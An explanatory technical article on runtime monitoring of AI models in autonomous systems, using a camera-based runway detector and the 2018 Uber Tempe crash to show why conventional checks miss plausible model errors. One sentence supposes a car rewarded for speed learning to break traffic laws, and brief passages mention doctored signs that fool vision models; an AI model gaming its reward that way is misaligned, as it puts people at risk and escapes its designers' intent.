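# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems for security, dependability, integrity and reliability threats caused by AI models

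## What is runtime monitoring of an autonomous system, and what does it protect?

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates to detect conditions or behaviour that make it unsafe to rely on. The practice is much older than current artificial intelligence. A watchdog timer, for example, restarts a computer that has stopped responding. Autonomous systems have made the task harder. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for long stretches without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a factory robot or an aircraft function that flies part of an approach. Many such systems depend on an AI model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI model can give a wrong answer while every program around it runs normally, so the usual signs of a broken computer don't appear.

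*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a landing aircraft as its test case. A camera photographs the ground ahead, an AI model draws a box around the runway in each picture, and a further calculation works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the picture. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also includes a visual landing guidance system among the worked use cases in its guidance on AI.

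The effect of an AI model's mistakes depends heavily on where the model sits in the system. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes the general path from sensors to actuators (the motors, brakes and control surfaces that move the machine). Perception picks out objects from the sensor data, usually with a neural network, the most common kind of AI model for images. A second function builds an up-to-date picture of the surroundings, a third chooses among goals, a fourth plans the commands, and a fifth maintains stored knowledge for the others. In a car, the whole cycle may repeat every tenth of a second. The runway detector is part of perception, near the start of the path, so its mistakes affect every later step. Even a planner that works correctly will steer to the wrong place if it is given the wrong position.

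Autonomy and AI do not always go together. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues give the examples of a rule-based autopilot, which is autonomous without AI, and a recommendation engine, which uses AI without being autonomous. They collected 128 works on the subject and found that researchers use the term "autonomous system" for anything from a simple controller to a complex learning agent.

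### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test a runway detector by running it on pictures for which they already know the right answer, but they can't test every picture it might encounter. Each runway looks different at different distances and angles, in low sun, or through a dirty lens. Developers use learned models because nobody can completely specify what a runway looks like, and for the same reason nobody can list every case to test. Dario and colleagues trained their detector on pictures of 22 runways and tested it on pictures of 79 others, which is a respectable test but still leaves out most of the world's runways.

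Aviation also aims for failure rates so low that testing can hardly demonstrate them. The University of Pisa's lecture slides *Dependability foundations* give 10⁻⁹ as a design target for the avionics failure rate. If the rate is per hour of flight, the usual unit, and stays constant at λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, engineers would need about 3/λ failure-free hours, or three billion hours, some 340,000 years of continuous flying. A camera model used alongside other instruments may not have to meet that target alone, but demonstrating even a target ten thousand times looser would take 34 years.

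*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, likewise concludes that no one can assess every scenario in advance, but attributes this to the "non-deterministic nature" of machine learning. That seems the weaker reason for a runway detector, because a trained detector will normally produce the same box for the same picture. The stronger reason is that developers cannot collect every picture it might be given. Systems that keep learning or adapting after release are harder still to assess, because the system in service is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues that these systems in particular need monitoring in operation.

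### What a monitor does

A monitor is a component that reads signals from the running system and accepts, rejects or flags what the model does. Naveed and colleagues suggest viewing monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. The comparison is only partly apt because a monitor in flight, unlike a tester, usually lacks the correct answer. It must rely on indirect evidence, such as the aircraft being outside its permitted approach path, an image being far darker than any in the training data, or the model's bounding box jumping sideways between images.

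Formal verification proves mathematically, before release, that a program satisfies a stated property on every possible run. A runtime monitor checks only the current run, but it works on the real system in real conditions. Proving the runway detector correct would also require a formula that is true of exactly those pixel arrays that show a runway, and nobody can write one.

Logging may record the same signals that a monitor reads. Investigators can use a flight recorder to learn why an approach went wrong, which may make the next flight safer, but a monitor has to flag a wrong position before it reaches the controls.

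Sifakis and Harel see a general movement away from ensuring correctness at design time and towards protecting systems during operation. They consider this shift necessary because established risk analysis assumes that engineers can list all causes of danger beforehand, which is impossible for a machine in an open environment. They also hold that simulation and testing remain the only realistic way to validate a whole system. Monitoring supplements simulation and testing but does not replace them.

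Anyone building a monitor must first define the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, that the system was designed for. Dario and colleagues specify an aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Their domain also requires that only one runway fits that position, and that the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible in clear daylight without fog or rain.

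Some of the stated limits are easy to check in flight, because satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the position and attitude. Weather is harder to check, and the pictures that Dario and colleagues used came with no record of it, so their monitor checked only the approach path. Of the 12,212 training pictures in the public collection they started from, only 7,868 (about 64 per cent) lay inside that path, and they discarded the rest.

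A model can be wrong even inside the operational design domain. For example, a picture of a pale concrete runway in desert sand may satisfy every condition above and still be an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. The model may still handle that picture correctly, and it may fail on another that looks ordinary. The set of inputs on which a given model is acceptably correct is called its model scope. Nobody can determine its exact boundary, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible picture.

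### Trust and trustworthiness

Monitors collect evidence about trustworthiness, the degree to which a system deserves reliance. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, and it can be too high or too low. A pilot may stop checking a detector that is often wrong, or switch off one that works well. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, call trust calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness in the situation at hand. Most engineers would accept trustworthiness as a matter of degree, but they call a system trustworthy only if it meets the user's requirements in all scenarios within its operational design domain. By that standard, failing in one kind of sunset could disqualify the runway detector.

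*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence", without reference to feelings. Under this definition, one system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures. An aircraft that steers by its runway detector without any check therefore trusts the detector completely, and an engineer who adds a working monitor reduces that trust. This fits the purpose of a monitor, which is to let people use a component without having to assume it will work correctly.

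### Four attributes without definitions

*Developing and Operating Artificial Intelligence Models in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Franch and colleagues, 2021) is a short work-in-progress paper that proposes continuously monitoring "security, dependability, integrity, and reliability threats caused by the AI model" during operation and combining the measurements into a single trustworthiness score. Its stated aim is to increase users' trust. Helping users calibrate their trust would be a better aim, because an accurate monitor will sometimes give them good reason to trust a system less.

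They do not define the four attributes, and their references offer little help. They cite "C. Green" through a blog post from the telecommunications company Ericsson (2020). The post presents Charles Green's equation for how far one person trusts a colleague, and suggests substituting an AI agent for the colleague. Ericsson then lists aspects of AI that differ from the four attributes: safety, transparency and explainability, traceability and accountability.

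In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. For the runway detector, that means correct boxes in successive images throughout the approach. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, which here means that the model on board is still the one the developers released and nothing has corrupted its data or software.

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability in two ways. The first is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The second, which is more useful for measurement, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. All systems fail sometimes, and the second definition gives a way to decide whether a system that has failed is still dependable, provided someone has specified how frequent and how severe failures can acceptably be. In this scheme,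 dependability includes reliability and integrity, along with availability (readiness for correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences) and maintainability.

Security also combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the context of security, an "improper" alteration means an unauthorised one. Integrity is therefore part of both dependability and security.

A single event can count under all four headings. Suppose an intruder replaces the file of weights, the numbers set inside the model during training. This breaches integrity and therefore security. If the model's boxes then go wrong, reliability suffers, and dependability with it. If radiation instead flips one bit in the same file, the damage to integrity may be just as great, but security is not breached because there is no attacker.

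In a third case, which fits the taxonomy badly, someone paints a pattern beside the runway that makes the model draw its box in the wrong place. The model's parameters are unchanged, and no one has broken into the system. Avižienis and colleagues would still call this an attack because it is a malicious external fault, but it is hard to say which of their three components of security it violates. For AI models, it is more practical to define security as protection against any deliberate attack.

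The attributes also differ in how long they take to check. A program can check integrity at any moment by comparing the weights on board with a reference copy. Reliability and dependability take longer to assess because they are properties of many pictures and many flights, so one wrong bounding box is little evidence about either.

The list of four omits safety, which is odd for a proposal about vehicles and robots, but the 2004 scheme places safety under dependability. Avižienis and colleagues note that safety can conflict with availability. For example, when a monitor rejects a box, it withholds a service that the pilot might have used.

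### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues use "threats" to mean faults, errors and failures, which form a chain. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service becomes incorrect.

In the desert runway example, the fault is the lack of pale runways on sand in the training data. It can lie dormant for years while the aircraft flies to other airports. When the aircraft approaches such a runway, the image activates the fault, and the model draws its box around a taxiway. The error spreads when the next component uses the wrong box to calculate a wrong position. If the autopilot steers by that position and the aircraft leaves its proper path, the landing system has failed.

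Whether something counts as a failure depends on where the system boundary is drawn. The detector's service is to output a box, so a wrong box is a failure of the detector. For the aircraft, it is a fault in one component, and nothing irreversible has happened yet. A threat caused by the AI model is therefore one in which the model fails and its failure enters the rest of the system as a fault. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues list energy supply problems and a malfunctioning component among the new situations that call for monitoring, but these start outside the model, even if they eventually reach it.

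Many errors never cause a failure. For example, the next image may produce a correct box that replaces the wrong one, or a second sensor may supply a better position. Monitoring adds a deliberate way to stop an error before it causes a failure. Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as detecting an error and then recovering from it, and Dario and colleagues classify monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms in the same sense.

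The detection mechanism can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm when the model is right or by giving no warning when the model is wrong. Over the desert runway, a false alarm might cause an unnecessary go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the approach and climbs away to try again, while a missed error leaves the autopilot steering for the taxiway.

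## How do threats from an AI model differ from ordinary software faults?

Conventional monitors look for signs that a machine has stopped working as its designers intended. On the landing aircraft, a watchdog timer detects that the computer running the runway detector has frozen, and a deadline check detects a box that arrives too late for the autopilot to use. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a box outside the picture. For the most critical functions, engineers install two or three identical units and compare their outputs, because a broken circuit in one unit will usually make its output differ.

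Avižienis and colleagues distinguish timing failures, in which the service comes too early or too late, from content failures, in which the information is wrong. They call a failure "unsignaled" when the system does not warn the user about it. A system can easily signal that a computer has frozen, but a content failure is much harder to signal if the wrong value is within the permitted range and every redundant unit produces it. AI models typically fail in this way. For example, a model that detects runways may produce a bounding box on time and of an ordinary size, but place it around a taxiway.

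### No complete specification

An engineer finds out whether an ordinary program is wrong by comparing its behaviour with its specification. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, depends on that comparison. Engineers verify each stage of development against the one before it, so that they can trace code back to the danger it is meant to prevent. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a training set breaks this traceability, because it is an incomplete list of examples used in place of a specification.

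Their own example is pedestrian recognition. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement for the whole car but, as with runways, no one can write complete rules for it. Partial rules are still possible. A pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a program can discard any taller detection. A similar rule for the runway detector might reject a box whose width does not fit the aircraft's distance from the runway. Such rules catch absurd answers, but they would miss a taxiway of roughly the right size that the detector mistook for a runway.

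The missing specification also weakens a standard testing method, which is to generate many unusual inputs and see what breaks. This works for conventional software because testers know what form the inputs can take. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that it is rarely feasible for neural networks. To generate a representative set of pictures, testers would need an accurate description of all the pictures the world can produce, and the researchers consider obtaining one as hard as training a network that never fails on new data.

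### Plausible errors

A program that tries to divide by zero normally stops with an error message. A neural network has no equivalent error because it performs the same multiplications and additions on any array of pixels and always produces an output. Most object detectors attach a confidence score to each bounding box, but the same weights produce both the score and the box. Dario and colleagues note that such networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that the box is right, though a low score is still a reason for suspicion.

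Developers also release models that they know will sometimes be wrong. Programmers treat each bug in an ordinary program as a defect to remove, but Salay and colleagues say that engineers must assume a model will fail periodically. An object detector that processes ten images a second and errs on one in a thousand will make an error every 100 seconds on average, even when it works exactly as released. The error rate is itself uncertain, because it is estimated from a limited set of test images that may include very few rare and dangerous situations.

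### Causes in data and training

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) attributes faults in AI systems to flawed algorithms, model design, and poor data in training or operation. In the desert runway example, a programmer who stepped through the detector's calculations would find them all correct.

A change in the surroundings can activate such a fault long after release. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe models that detect polyps, small growths in the bowel, in medical images. Detection rates fell significantly when the images came from a different hospital or were taken under different lighting, although the developers had used training methods intended to prevent this. Replacing the camera on an aircraft could have the same effect on the runway detector, even though its program and weights would be unchanged and it would still pass every self-test.

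Some faults that appear to belong to the model are conventional software faults. Salay and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose connections change at random during operation, which is a fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network are specific to machine learning, as are faults in the reward, the score that some models learn to maximise. A car rewarded for arriving quickly might learn to break traffic laws, a problem related to AI agents taking unsanctioned actions.

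Conventional software faults remain common in systems that use AI models. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) draws on 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems built on AI agents. These faults occur in the connections to outside tools and in the computing environment, as well as in the reasoning components. Engineers who add a monitor for the model therefore still need conventional checks such as watchdog timers.

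### Why identical copies fail together

ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel units for functions at its highest risk level. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical units work against physical faults, because hardware components tend to break independently. Identical units can also work against "elusive" design faults, which depend on a rare combination of conditions inside the program, so a second attempt often succeeds. "Solid" design faults recur whenever the same input does, and tolerating them requires units that different teams designed separately. A trained object detector's fault is normally solid, because every copy draws the same wrong bounding box on the same image.

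A second unit gives less protection when its errors are correlated with those of the first. Let p be the probability that each unit is wrong on a given picture, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is one in a thousand and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), both units are wrong once in a million pictures. If the models and pictures are identical (ρ = 1), both are wrong once in a thousand, so the second unit adds no protection. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes both units wrong about a hundred times more often than independent errors would.

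Salay and colleagues suggest using pedestrian recognisers with different models and different training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of failure. This lowers ρ but is unlikely to bring it to zero, because separate faults, especially omissions, can lead to similar errors, as Avižienis and colleagues observe. For example, two teams who collect their pictures independently may both leave out pale runways on sand.

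### Retraining

A developer who finds the desert fault can add desert pictures and retrain the model, but retraining may change any of the weights, including those the model uses for wet asphalt. Salay and colleagues call the underlying problem instability. Training adjusts the weights until it reaches a local optimum, a setting that no small change would improve. A large network has many local optima, so a second run can end in a very different one, even on the same data. Results from the earlier safety assessment may then no longer apply. Salay and colleagues base this argument on how training works and did not measure how often fixing one fault causes another.

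Retraining a model can cause new faults, as can patching ordinary software. A programmer who patches software can usually see which other functions depend on the changed line and concentrate the new tests there. Developers have no such guide after retraining a model, so they have to repeat the whole set of tests. They may also have to readjust any monitor that reads signals from inside the model.

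The problem is greatest in end-to-end learning, where a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. If parts of the network come to specialise in different tasks, retraining can change those roles arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. End-to-end learning also makes monitoring harder because there may be no intermediate result, such as a box around the runway, for a monitor to check.

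### Attacks through inputs alone

Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, cite a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee that gave the attackers control of critical functions. Defences against such attacks include encrypting and authenticating the messages on the vehicle's internal network. Ranjbar and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone places a doctored road sign in view of the car's camera, without touching the vehicle. These defences would not stop it, because the picture is genuine and comes from a genuine camera.

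Hostile inputs are also an old problem in conventional software. A message too long for the memory set aside for it can let an intruder take over a program, but a programmer can fix that particular flaw by adding a check on the message's length. A model's weakness to altered road signs has no single location that a programmer can fix, and a rule that rejected every altered sign would need a definition of an unaltered one. Detectors for such attacks exist, but researchers dispute how well they work.

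The table compares a model-caused threat with a conventional one for each of the four attributes that Martínez-Fernández and colleagues proposed to monitor. In every row, the check in the last column would catch the conventional threat but miss the model-caused one.

| Attribute | Threat caused by the AI model | Conventional counterpart | Conventional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A doctored sign makes the model misread a speed limit | An intruder sends false braking commands over the car's network | Authentication of messages |
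| Dependability | The model misses runways in low sun more often than is acceptable | The computer restarts more often than is acceptable | Count of restarts |
| Integrity | Someone corrupts the training data before release, so the approved model is already faulty | Someone alters the program file after release | Comparison with a reference copy |
| Reliability | The model's classification of one object keeps changing between pictures | A loose connector interrupts the camera signal | Time limit on the arrival of each picture |

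The integrity row shows that comparing the onboard weights with a reference copy cannot detect damage done during training, because the reference copy contains the same damage. The comparison proves only that nobody has changed the model since its release.

### Malfunction and insufficient performance

Under ISO 26262, a danger to people counts as a hazard only if a malfunctioning vehicle system causes it. This definition covers a failed memory chip that corrupts the model's output, but it fits poorly when a model works as released and cannot recognise a pale runway, because nothing has malfunctioned.

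A second automotive standard, ISO 21448, addresses this gap. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes the standard's 2019 edition as covering unreasonable risk from insufficient performance of the intended function or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The field calls this the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A driver who stops watching the road because the automation seems competent is a plausible example of foreseeable misuse. Salay and colleagues had already recommended in 2017 widening the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262 to include harm of this kind.

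The boundary between the standards is not always clear. If a worker labels a thousand taxiways as runways, the resulting model performs insufficiently, but a human mistake caused it, much as a programming mistake causes a bug. Salay and colleagues say that an ISO 26262 analysis should also look for faults in the training set. The vocabulary is inconsistent too. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts definitions in which an error, such as a human mistake, causes a fault in the software. The 2004 taxonomy reverses the order, so a fault causes an error.

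This distinction determines what evidence a monitor needs to collect. Self-tests can reveal many malfunctions, because a broken part behaves differently from a working one. To detect insufficient performance, a monitor has to compare the model's output with something outside the model, such as another sensor or the object's earlier positions. Putzer and Wozniak doubt that even the two standards together are enough, because they think both assume a closed environment, while autonomous systems meet situations their designers did not imagine.

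### The 2018 Uber test-car death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

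The system predicted where an object would go from its class and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the system had already detected it. The class usually supplied a goal. For example, the system generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the system assumed they were standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its history and treated it as a new object.

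| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
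| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the system changed her classification, it erased the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. When it kept a classification, it assumed that her goal was to travel along the lane. The system had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could still have predicted her crossing from her measured speed and direction if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

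The delay in detecting the emergency left the car too little room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so a car travelling at 44.6 mph needed about 42 metres to stop. Based on the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the collision. When the system detected the emergency 1.4 seconds later, about 20 metres remained and the car needed about 40. The system then held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concern about false alarms. After that it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

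The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A watchdog timer would have found the computer running, and a deadline check would not have raised an alarm as long as classes and paths kept arriving. A range check would have passed "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" because all three were permitted values. A second identical computer with the same sensor data would normally have made the same mistakes. The car was on a mapped route and a dry road, below the 45 mph limit, so it was also within Uber's stated operating conditions, which did not restrict driving at night. A monitor that looked for repeated changes in one object's class could have detected them more than two seconds before the collision.

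The car had a separately designed safety system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so these results are probably optimistic, but they illustrate the value of a second system with a different design.

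The unstable classification was the kind of error a learned component makes, but the rule that discarded the tracking history was an ordinary design decision, which Uber later changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran its revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. It also included many other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own.

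The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The case is good evidence that a perception error can escape conventional checks, but weaker evidence of how often such errors alone lead to deaths.

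### Are these just design faults?

A detector that mistakes a taxiway for a runway can be treated as having a design fault, and engineers have dealt with design faults for decades. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues classifies faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether they arise during development or use and whether anyone intended harm. Under this taxonomy, the missing desert pictures are an internal development fault that people introduced without malice. The taxonomy also allows for a missing or wrong specification. It defines failure by what the system is for, so a service can satisfy its written specification and still fail.

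Salay and colleagues accept part of the objection. They consider some machine-learning faults distinctive, but not the resulting failures. A fault in a model can only cause incorrect outputs for some inputs, and most software failures take the same form, so they conclude that the existing ISO 26262 methods for analysing failures still apply. This seems right for the consequences of an error, since an autopilot given a wrong position will leave its path whether the error came from a bug or a model.

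The objection is much weaker for detecting the error in time. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that people may recognise a specification fault only after seeing its consequences, and that recognising it may take judgement. Accident investigators can spend a year on that judgement, but a monitor in a car may have to detect the error within a tenth of a second.

Dario and colleagues could only partly match failures of AI models to the taxonomy's main groups of faults. A picture from outside the operational design domain is usually recognisable as an interaction fault, which enters from the environment during use. It is far harder to tell which ordinary-looking picture will activate a development fault hidden in the weights. The researchers therefore call an input a "data threat" if it could make the model fail, whether or not it does. A monitor can look for such inputs without identifying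 the fault behind them, but it will sometimes reject a picture that the model would have handled correctly.

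## What should be observed while the system is operating?

The computer that runs a runway detector produces far more readings than any monitor can use, from processor temperatures to the values inside the detector's neural network. Engineers often choose among them by judgement or use whatever data is available. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes deriving what to monitor from the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

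Developers write the safety case before release, so it depends on predictions about how the system will behave and where people will use it. Some of these predictions may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy go through the safety case claim by claim and consider which foreseeable events in operation could defeat each one. They record each possibility as a "challenge claim", together with the counter-evidence that would show it had come true. A monitor should look for this counter-evidence.

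One example is the object detector of a self-driving car. Its safety case claims that the test vehicle adequately represents the cars on the road. Fitting a different camera later would undermine this claim, because the old test results might no longer apply, so the operator needs a record of every change to the vehicle. Some of the nine monitors derived for this example are measurements, such as the light levels in the pictures or whether the lidar, a laser distance sensor, still delivers data. Others are written records, such as bug reports, operators' incident reports and a maintenance record that shows when someone last calibrated the camera.

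Each monitor has a trigger. The trigger for missed pedestrians is a fleet-wide rate per 1,000 miles that is more than 10 per cent above the rate in tests. The example car performed comfortably better in tests than its safety requirement, so reaching the trigger is an early warning and does not prove that the car is dangerous.

A trigger this tight is reliable only after a lot of driving. Suppose the tests found one miss per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently. Even if nothing has changed, about 26 per cent of 1,000-mile stretches will contain two or more misses and exceed the trigger by chance. If N is the expected number of misses, chance variation is about √N, so a 10 per cent rise can be distinguished from chance at the usual 95 per cent level only when 0.1N exceeds 1.645√N. That takes about 270 misses, or 270,000 miles. A fleet of a thousand cars could drive that far in a few days,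 but a single car would need many years.

The method covers only events that someone foresees. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated it on a simplified example and did not test whether the resulting monitors catch real problems. The method's main advantage is that engineers can justify each monitor by pointing to the claim it protects, and can see which claims have no monitor.

Developers who have formally verified part of a system can also monitor the assumptions behind the proof. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how engineers write an assumption about the environment as a formal expression and use it in both the proof and the monitor. If the assumption is violated during operation, the proof no longer covers the situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists other properties that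 monitors can check, including timing requirements, limits on uncertainty and safety invariants (conditions that must hold at every moment).

### From hazard to signal on the landing aircraft

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety argument for a model used in safety-critical aviation has to connect the model's accuracy and training data to hazards for the whole aircraft, because studying the model in isolation is not enough. The paper's hypothetical system uses cameras to align an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown, but the same reasoning applies to the approach before landing.

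The hazard on the approach is that the autopilot steers towards the ground beside the runway. The model can contribute by causing a wrong position that the autopilot accepts. The safety case must therefore claim that the position calculated from each picture is close enough to the true one. This claim assumes that the camera points where the software expects, the stored runway dimensions are correct, and the model has found the right strip of ground.

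No instrument can directly confirm that a vision model has found the right strip of ground, but a monitor can check whether the model's output fits the runway's known shape. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a model to mark known points on the runway, such as its corners, instead of drawing a box. Their software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the marked points, then calculates where the points should appear from there. If the mismatch is large relative to the model's predicted uncertainty, the marks don't fit the known shape and the monitor rejects them. The monitor doesn't rely on the predicted uncertainty alone, because the model can be overconfident.

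This signal does not reveal every error. Four corners with two picture coordinates each give eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and attitude account for six unknowns, which leaves the equivalent of only two numbers for detecting a disagreement. If the model shifts all four corners so that they match the same runway seen from somewhere else, the fit is perfect and the monitor accepts a wrong position. A taxiway with the right proportions could cause this.

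The engineer therefore needs a second signal that doesn't come from the camera image. Satellite navigation is the obvious choice, but *PASS* (2026), which presents a simulator for developing such checks, describes camera-based landing as particularly important when satellite signals are missing or unreliable. Motion sensors can cover a short loss of signal, but their position error grows with time. The quality of the satellite signal also needs to be monitored, because without that signal the corner check loses its backup.

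### Places to look

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues proposed measuring their four attributes from the system's sensor data about its surroundings and from measurements of the model, such as its accuracy. The table lists several other sources.

| Where to look | Example signals | Attributes informed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Altitude, lighting, weather, permitted area | Dependability | Model errors in permitted conditions |
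| Sensors and inputs | Camera drift, missing lidar data, unusual brightness | Reliability, integrity of data, security against some attacks | Ordinary-looking pictures that the model misreads |
| Internal activity of the model | Values in the network's later layers | Dependability, sometimes security | Errors that leave a normal pattern |
| Outputs of the model | Confidence, box size, changes of class | Reliability | Steady, plausible errors and objects the model never detects |
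| Whole vehicle | Hard braking, distance to obstacles, repeated replanning | Dependability | The cause, and errors that happened to do no harm |
| Computing platform | Response time, memory use, software version | Integrity, reliability, security | Wrong answers from a healthy computer |
| People | Takeovers, requests for remote help, complaints | Mainly dependability | Errors that nobody notices |

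Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German aerospace centre DLR, list altitude range, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geofence (a boundary on the map) as possible limits on an aviation system's operating conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that it can be uncertain whether the system is in conditions such as "rain" or "night". If a model decides this from camera images, the monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it is supposed to check.

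Some limits on the aircraft can be converted into limits on the camera image. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this to check a dataset of runway images, and a monitor could check the same image properties in flight. For example, software can calculate where the runway should appear in the image from the aircraft's position and the camera's geometry. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), published work on camera-based landing rarely describes the operational design domain in detail, so outsiders can seldom check whether a monitor covers all of it.

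A model's internal activity consists of the numbers the network computes between receiving the picture and producing the box. These numbers reflect how this particular model processed the picture, which no external sensor can show. Rules about them are hard to write. Dario and colleagues note that a rule about a neuron's value means very little to a safety engineer, so monitors of this kind usually learn from data what normal activity looks like.

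Output signals would have been useful in the Tempe crash, where the class of one object kept changing. They are much less useful for an object that the model never detects, because there is no output to examine.

Measurements of the whole vehicle relate most directly to actual harm and can reveal errors from any component, but they often arrive late. A good outcome can also hide bad behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, uses the term "unsafe success" for completing a task by violating a constraint, as when a car arrives on time after running a red light. It recommends logging near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections as well as accidents.

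On the computing platform, response time is among the most common measurements in the review by Naveed and colleagues. It matters because a correct answer can be out of date by the time it arrives. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, a half-second delay leaves the calculated position 35 metres behind the aircraft.

Driver takeovers and requests for remote help are both imperfect indicators of model errors. A driver may take over because the car made a mistake or because the driver is nervous, so the number of takeovers depends on the driver's trust as well as the car's reliability. If the number falls, the model may have improved or drivers may have stopped paying attention, as the operator in Tempe did. Requests for remote help seldom reveal errors that the model makes confidently, because a vehicle normally contacts remote staff when its software detects a difficulty.

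### Three regions of input

Dario and colleagues classify pictures that pose a threat by where they lie relative to the operational design domain and the training data. A picture may be outside the domain, such as one taken five nautical miles from the runway, or inside it but unlike the training data, such as the pale runway in desert sand. It may also closely resemble the training data and still make the model fail. Each case needs its own kind of monitor because the evidence of the threat is in a different place.

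Operational design domain monitors check position, attitude and similar readings against written rules before the model processes the image. Engineers can inspect these rules and potentially have them certified. They cannot write a comparable rule for detecting images unlike the training data, because nobody has a full description of what the training images have in common.

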